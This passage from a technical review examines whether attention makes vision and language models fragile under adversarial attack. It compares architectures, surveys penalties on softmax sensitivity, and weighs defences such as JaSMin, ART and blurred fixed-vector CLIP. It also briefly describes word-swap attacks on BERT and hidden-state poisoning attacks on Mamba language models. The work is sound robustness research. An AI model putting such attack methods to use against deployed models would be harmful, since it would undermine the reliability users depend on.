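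*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of vision network. VMamba reads the image patches along four paths, so information from any patch can reach any other. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows in each layer, and MambaVision combines state-space layers with attention. The table shows the base-size models. The one-step attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

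| Model | How it mixes patches | Corruption error (lower is better) | Accuracy with half the patches blanked | Accuracy under one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Global attention | 42.3 | 89.2 | 24.2 |
| Swin-B | Local attention | 65.0 | 93.3 | 54.8 |
| VMamba-B | State-space scans | 53.8 | 90.9 | 51.2 |
| MambaVision-B | State-space scans and attention | 49.6 | 78.9 | 52.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolution | 56.9 | 88.8 | 51.3 |

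ViT-B, which uses global attention, did best on common corruptions but worst under the one-step attack. Neither result isolates the effect of attention. Malik and colleagues think ViT-B's low corruption error may come from pretraining on a larger image dataset. One-step attacks can also exaggerate a vision transformer's relative weakness, and a 20-step attack reduced every model's accuracy almost to zero. VMamba's result is more informative because it also uses information from across the whole image, yet it did about as well as ConvNeXt under the one-step attack.

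The ranking also depended on the dataset when small versions of the networks were trained on attacked images. VMamba did best and ViT worst on a set of full-size photographs, but ViT did better than the Mamba-based networks on CIFAR-10, whose images contain far fewer patches.

*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) controls for training more closely by comparing vision models with self-attention, Mamba and linear attention that were pretrained with the same method. Linear attention also connects all the tokens but leaves out the softmax. Self-attention gave the best ordinary accuracy, followed by Mamba and then linear attention, and Mamba remained competitive on altered versions of ImageNet. The difference between self-attention and linear attention suggests that connecting all the tokens does not determine robustness by itself.

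*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of one-layer models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, some of them corrupted. Mamba needs larger training batches and more training steps than a linear transformer, but the analysis agrees with earlier experiments in which Mamba did better when many examples were outliers. The analysis doesn't cover softmax attention.

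For text, *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) compares Mamba with the transformer Pythia. The two models are unusually well matched, with 2.8 billion parameters each and the same training text. But Pythia scores so low on the chosen benchmark that an attack has little room to lower its score, so the researchers added a stronger transformer. The attacks also target the state that Mamba carries through a text, so they test Mamba's particular weakness, much as Attention-Fool tests a transformer's.

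A large difference in sensitivity between models can mean very little if they haven't learned the task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), a one-step attack multiplied Mamba's prediction error by 17 and a transformer's by 1.9. Neither model predicted returns with meaningful skill, and the researchers declined to rank their robustness.

### When an attacker chooses one patch

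A single patch with freely chosen pixels is the perturbation most likely to expose a weakness in attention. Gu and colleagues compared vision transformers with ResNets under conditions they describe as fair. They found that the transformers withstood naturally corrupted patches better but were more vulnerable to optimised ones. They attribute both results to attention.

Patch position affects the comparison. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) reports that vision transformers are about equally vulnerable wherever the patch is, while ResNets are highly vulnerable to patches in the centre and much less vulnerable to those in the corners. ResNet50's relatively good result against Lovisotto and colleagues' corner patches therefore probably overstates its general robustness.

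Bai and colleagues found that a well-trained ResNet resisted texture patches slightly better than DeiT-S. The patches came from a fixed collection of textures, so the result doesn't settle how the two models compare when an attacker can choose every pixel. Gu and colleagues' finding is the best comparative evidence that attention creates a particular weakness. But vision transformers and ResNets also differ in how they divide the image, normalise hidden states and combine neighbouring pixels, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

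## Changing the attention layer to test the cause

Researchers can test the role of attention more directly by changing only how attention behaves within one architecture. If sensitive attention causes wrong answers, making it less sensitive should prevent some of them.

Higher robust accuracy after changing the attention layer doesn't prove that attention caused the sensitivity. Most attacks on images use gradients to find harmful inputs, so tiny or erratic gradients can make an attack fail even though such inputs still exist. Finding them requires an attack adapted to the new design. The change may also have altered something besides attention, or made the network worse on clean inputs.

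### Penalising sensitive softmax rows

Yudin and colleagues turned their bound on the softmax into a training penalty called JaSMin. For every head, it takes the row of attention weights with the highest bound and adds the logarithm of that bound to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{model}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{heads}}\max_i\,\log\Bigl[p_{i(1)}\bigl(1-p_{i(1)}+p_{i(2)}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

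Here *p*<sub>*i*(1)</sub> and *p*<sub>*i*(2)</sub> are the two largest weights in row *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A row can satisfy the penalty either by spreading attention widely or by putting almost all of it on one token. For example, if training brings the bound down to 0.1, the largest weight must be either below about 0.11 or above about 0.89.

A second version favours spreading attention by penalising the ratio between the bound and the same expression for the *k*-th largest weight. This ratio is lowest when the top *k* weights are equal. This version doesn't work directly with a causal mask, because the first *k* − 1 tokens of a text have fewer than *k* tokens to attend to.

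Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned a base-size vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, or 4/255 where stated. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks, one of which uses no derivatives.

| Data and training | Clean | One-step attack | Four-step attack | Four-step, 4/255 | AutoAttack |
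|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, usual | 91.1 | 46.6 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, first penalty | 88.8 | 48.3 | 32.6 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ratio penalty, *k* = 10 | 91.1 | 48.9 | 30.3 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Imagenette, usual | 98.0 | 70.1 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| Imagenette, ratio penalty, *k* = 30 | 97.1 | 68.7 | 48.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| Imagenette, ratio penalty, *k* = 70 | 96.4 | 66.3 | 46.0 | 18.6 | 12.0 |

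On CIFAR-100, the penalty considerably lowered the spectral norm of the Jacobian for everything after the patch embedding, as intended. Accuracy under the four-step attacks rose by 1 to 6 points, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 2.2 points. But under AutoAttack, the network still misclassified at least 96 per cent of the CIFAR-100 pictures and 88 per cent of the Imagenette ones. Sensitive softmax rows therefore seem to explain only a small part of these errors, and the attacks must also have worked through other parts of the network, such as the values or the feed-forward blocks.

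Even the small gains may be partly illusory, because Yudin and colleagues used only standard attacks. The penalty pushes rows towards the two extremes where the softmax derivative is close to zero, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that standard attacks neglect the weight path when its derivatives are small. The obvious adapted test would be to attack the scores before the softmax, as Lovisotto and colleagues did.

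### Penalising the derivatives of the attention output

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, report much larger gains from a broader penalty. Their Attention-Regularized Transformer relies on a table *A* that sets an upper limit on every derivative of the attention output:

$$\left|\frac{\partial o_{if}}{\partial x_{jg}}\right|\le A_{ifjg}.$$

The indices *i* and *f* identify one entry of one output vector, and *j* and *g* identify one entry of one input vector. Training minimises 1 − λ times the usual loss plus λ times the sum of all entries in the table.

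They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB film reviews and on QNLI, a yes-or-no task built from question-and-answer data. For each task, they attacked 1,000 test texts and allowed changes to at most 40 per cent of the tokens. TextFooler swaps in synonyms, BERT-Attack uses replacements that a language model proposes, and TextBugger mixes typos with word swaps.

| Task and training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
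|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, usual | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Film reviews, with penalty | 91.9 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| QNLI, usual | 90.6 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| QNLI, with penalty | 90.7 | 64.5 | 43.4 | 42.3 |

BERT-Attack and TextBugger don't use derivatives in embedding space, so small derivatives alone would not stop them. If these numbers hold up, they are the best evidence from any of the design changes that a less sensitive attention layer prevents errors.

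They are weaker evidence about attention weights, because the penalty also covers the value path. Both paths contain the value matrix, so halving that matrix halves every derivative in the table. Doubling the output matrix that follows then restores the layer's original output. Training can therefore reduce the penalty without changing what the network computes.

In one middle layer of a vision transformer, the sum of the table's entries fell from 833 to 0.04, a factor of about 20,000. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so the value path's contribution to the table's sum can shrink only if the value matrix shrinks. A fall this large suggests that the matrices became much smaller, but it is weak evidence that the attention weights became steadier.

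Other details make it hard to tell what the penalty did. For BERT and a text of 256 tokens, the full table would have about 39 billion entries per layer, but the penalty only lengthened training on the film reviews from 4.48 to 4.52 minutes per pass through the data, so the software presumably computes an approximation. Accuracy under TextFooler also stayed between 81.5 and 85.3 per cent for every λ from 0.1 to 0.9, with no clear trend. Either the weakest penalty was already strong enough or something else in the training was responsible. The loss in clean accuracy is uncertain too, because clean accuracy on the film reviews is 91.9 per cent in the main results but as high as 99.89 per cent in the tests of different λ values.

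The image results raise similar doubts. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the penalty raised a small vision transformer's accuracy from 45.6 to 51.2 per cent under a one-step attack. Under PGD-2, an iterative attack with apparently only two steps, judging by its name, accuracy rose from 22.4 to 48.3 per cent. Clean accuracy fell from 87.1 to 85.1 per cent. But in ConViT, a transformer with some features of a convolutional network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 64.7 to 85.7 per cent. A penalty on sensitivity is unlikely to add 21 points, so the models trained with and without it may have differed in other ways.

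On CIFAR-100, the small vision transformer trained with the penalty was also slightly more accurate under the iterative attack PGD-2 (26.3 per cent) than under the one-step attack (25.5 per cent). An iterative attack should normally do at least as much harm as a one-step attack, so this can be a sign that the derivatives are a poor guide for the attack. Bouri and colleagues tried no other attacks on images.

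They also calculate how far a text's embeddings can move before the answer might change. These distances are not guarantees, because the proof limits how far the leading class's score can fall but does not account for a rival's score rising at the same time. If the leading class is ahead by 1, its score falling by 0.6 while the rival's rises by 0.6 changes the answer, although neither change exceeds the lead.

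*ProTransformer* (2024), which presents another defence for the attention layer, gives a reason to include the values. The attention output is the vector *z* that minimises

$$\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2 .$$

Because the distances are squared, a value far from the rest pulls the output strongly towards itself. In BERT, attacks on film reviews tended to replace important tokens with ones whose values were further from the clean output. Such a replacement changes the output even if every attention weight stays fixed.

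### A first attention layer that ignores the picture

Training on attacked pictures can make attention insensitive without a special penalty. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, examined versions of CLIP made robust this way. They copied parts of one such version, FARE, into standard CLIP step by step. They tested each hybrid under AutoAttack, with a limit of 4/255, on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories.

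Standard CLIP misclassified every attacked picture. Replacing its patch embedding with FARE's raised accuracy on these pictures to 55.0 per cent. Replacing its first attention layer as well raised accuracy to 80.7 per cent, and replacing later layers added little more.

FARE's first attention layer produced almost the same output for every picture. Its outputs for two random photographs had an average similarity of 0.985, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. Its class token attended mostly to bright, blank areas instead of the edges and textures of objects. Nie and colleagues suggest that white areas absorb small perturbations. That can be only part of the explanation, because an attacker who can't brighten a white pixel can still darken it by the full amount.

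They then tried to reproduce the effect in standard CLIP without retraining it. A blur filter removes fine detail from the picture, and a fixed set of vectors *F* replaces most or all of the first attention layer's output *h*:

$$\hat h=\alpha F+\beta h .$$

The three versions that take *F* from a robust model set β to zero, so the layer's output is the same for every picture. In another version, Nie and colleagues optimised *F* on 2,000 attacked pictures, with α at 0.8 and β at 0.2. The table shows what each part of the defence contributes. Food101 contains photographs of food, and EuroSAT contains satellite images.

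| Change to CLIP | Caltech256: clean | Attacked | Food101: clean | Attacked | EuroSAT: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 54.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed vectors | 88.3 | 44.2 | 84.1 | 16.3 | 42.2 | 1.8 |
| Blur | 87.3 | 57.5 | 85.8 | 30.3 | 52.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 86.9 | 82.5 | 80.6 | 71.3 | 46.2 | 36.7 |

The second row comes closest to a test of attention. Holding the first layer's output nearly fixed prevented almost half of the errors on Caltech256 but hardly any on the satellite images, where it also lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points. Blurring the image, which doesn't modify the attention layer, helped more on all three datasets. The fixed vectors suppress changes in the values as well as the weights, so the result reflects attention's whole contribution, not just the effect of the weights.

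The attacks may also have been too weak. With fixed vectors from standard CLIP, accuracy averaged over 16 datasets was 48.4 per cent under the main part of AutoAttack but 39.2 per cent under PGD, an older and usually weaker attack. Under a third attack, doubling the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy only from 54.0 to 53.9 per cent, although a limit twice as large should help an attacker considerably. Nie and colleagues used several standard attacks, including one that doesn't use derivatives, but none designed to get around the blur and the fixed vectors.

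The combination did preserve clean accuracy better than retraining. Across the 16 datasets, the version with optimised vectors scored 67.0 per cent on clean pictures and 57.2 under attack, while FARE scored 56.2 and 52.8. In Qwen3-VL, a newer model that answers questions about pictures, the combination raised accuracy under attack from 37.9 to 73.8 per cent without losing accuracy on clean pictures.

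### Why concentrated attention is both stable and fragile

JaSMin's first version allows attention to fall almost entirely on one token. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that a layer capable of such attention is the most fragile kind. They study attention maps as explanations of a network's decisions, so they measure how much an attack can change the map, not how often it changes the answer.

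Their proof considers the lowest attention entropy a layer can reach. Suppose an attack can produce any attention map with entropy at or above that minimum. Raising the minimum rules out some of those maps, so the largest possible change in the attention map can't grow. If the minimum equals the entropy of uniform attention, the map can't change.

Below that extreme, a minimum entropy offers limited protection. Without a minimum, a row can move all its weight from one token to another, a Euclidean distance of 1.41. Suppose there are 100 tokens and the minimum is the entropy of attention spread evenly over ten of them. One token can still hold 64 per cent of the weight if the other 99 share the rest equally, and moving that peak to another token covers a distance of 0.90.

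The conclusion is compatible with the bound from Yudin and colleagues, even though that bound is close to zero for nearly one-hot rows (rows with almost all their weight on one token). Their bound describes tiny perturbations, while the entropy limit describes the largest possible movement. The table illustrates the difference with two tokens. It gives the weight that moves from the first token to the second when the gap between their scores shifts in the second token's favour.

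| Shift in the gap | Equal scores at first | First token 6 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 0.995 |

The smallest shift moves the concentrated row about a hundred times less than the even row, but the largest moves it twice as far, because the first token started with nearly all the weight. The two rows are equally sensitive when the shift equals the first token's original lead in score. Concentrated attention is therefore less sensitive to rounding errors, but an image patch whose pixels can be set freely may change the scores by more than that lead.

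Neither result gives the size of the input change needed to shift the scores that far. The entropy proof assumes that the attack can reach every permitted map, no matter how small the perturbation is.

Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the direction of their argument. In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, higher learning rates lowered the average attention entropy from 5.3, where attention is practically uniform, to between 4.0 and 4.9 depending on the layer. In the first layer, attention maps that were further from uniform changed more under attack. Adversarial training brought entropy close to its maximum.

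They also replaced the softmax with an attention function whose weights need not sum to one. This made the maps steadier with a high learning rate, but only when the activation function was GELU, so removing the normalisation isn't enough by itself. Clean accuracy was comparable on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but the gap between training and test accuracy widened on a smaller dataset. It remains unclear whether steadier maps also meant fewer wrong answers, and Jain and Wallace had shown that a map can change greatly without changing the prediction.

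*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) likewise argues that smoother attention makes a model less sensitive to its input. One way to smooth attention is to divide all the scores by a constant, called the temperature. But high temperatures also make attention less selective, because they push the weights towards uniform values, which don't distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones.

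### Keeping attention scores from growing

The methods that large models use to control attention scores were developed because queries and keys can grow longer during training, which raises the scores and concentrates the attention. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues linked very low attention entropy, called entropy collapse, to unstable training. They also proved that the lowest entropy a layer can reach falls roughly exponentially as its query and key matrices grow.

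Yudin and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the instability. The gradients that update the query and key matrices contain the softmax derivative, which approaches zero as one token's attention weight approaches one. A near-zero derivative makes a row of attention weights less sensitive to tiny perturbations, but it also weakens the training signal to these matrices.

Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to a standard length before computing the scores. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes the training of small language models, uses the form

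$$s_{ij}=\gamma\,\frac{q_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(q_i)}\cdot\frac{k_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(k_j)},$$

where RMS is the typical size of a vector's entries and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. Longer queries or keys no longer raise the scores. Score clipping instead leaves the scores alone until they exceed a set threshold, then pulls them back.

*QK-Normed MLA* (2026) compares clipping with normalisation in models with 400 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. With clipping, the largest score fluctuated near the threshold. With normalisation, it stayed lower, and the gradients had fewer large spikes. Over a longer stretch of the normalised run, the largest score still rose slowly before levelling off, because normalisation limits the lengths but not the learned scales.

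Normalisation is now common. According to *SwiftQK* (2026), the vision transformer ViT-22B and several recent series of open language models adopted it. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) also calls it widely adopted but argues that it discards useful information about the lengths of queries and keys. A query's length controls how sharply it attends, and a key's length controls how strongly its token attracts different queries. The paper's alternative encodes length as a bounded pattern. In models with 190 million to 7 billion parameters, this gave a lower loss than either standard or normalised attention.

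All these arguments concern training, and there appears to be no direct test of whether query-key normalisation or clipping makes a trained model more robust to changed inputs. The normalisation formula suggests only partial protection. An attacker can no longer raise a key's score by lengthening the key, but can still raise it by turning the key towards the queries. With 64 entries in each query and key and γ at 1, scores can range from −64 to 64, or from −8 to 8 if they are divided by 8 as in ordinary attention. A rise of 5.3 is enough to give one of 197 equally weighted tokens half the attention. Normalisation can also magnify a small change to a very short key, since it divides by the key's length.

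The nearest evidence is discouraging. Bouri and colleagues' image tests included LipsFormer, a vision transformer whose cosine-normalised attention also removes the lengths of queries and keys. It was less accurate than the ordinary transformer in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and attack. L2 attention, which was designed to give the layer a finite Lipschitz constant, did worse in 17 of the 18.

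Both designs were usually less accurate on clean pictures too, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. In the small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, ordinary attention kept 26 per cent of its clean accuracy under PGD-2, L2 attention 17 per cent and LipsFormer 6 per cent. LipsFormer also changes other parts of the network, so the normalised scores may not be the cause of its result. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use query-key normalisation, then attack both through their attention scores.
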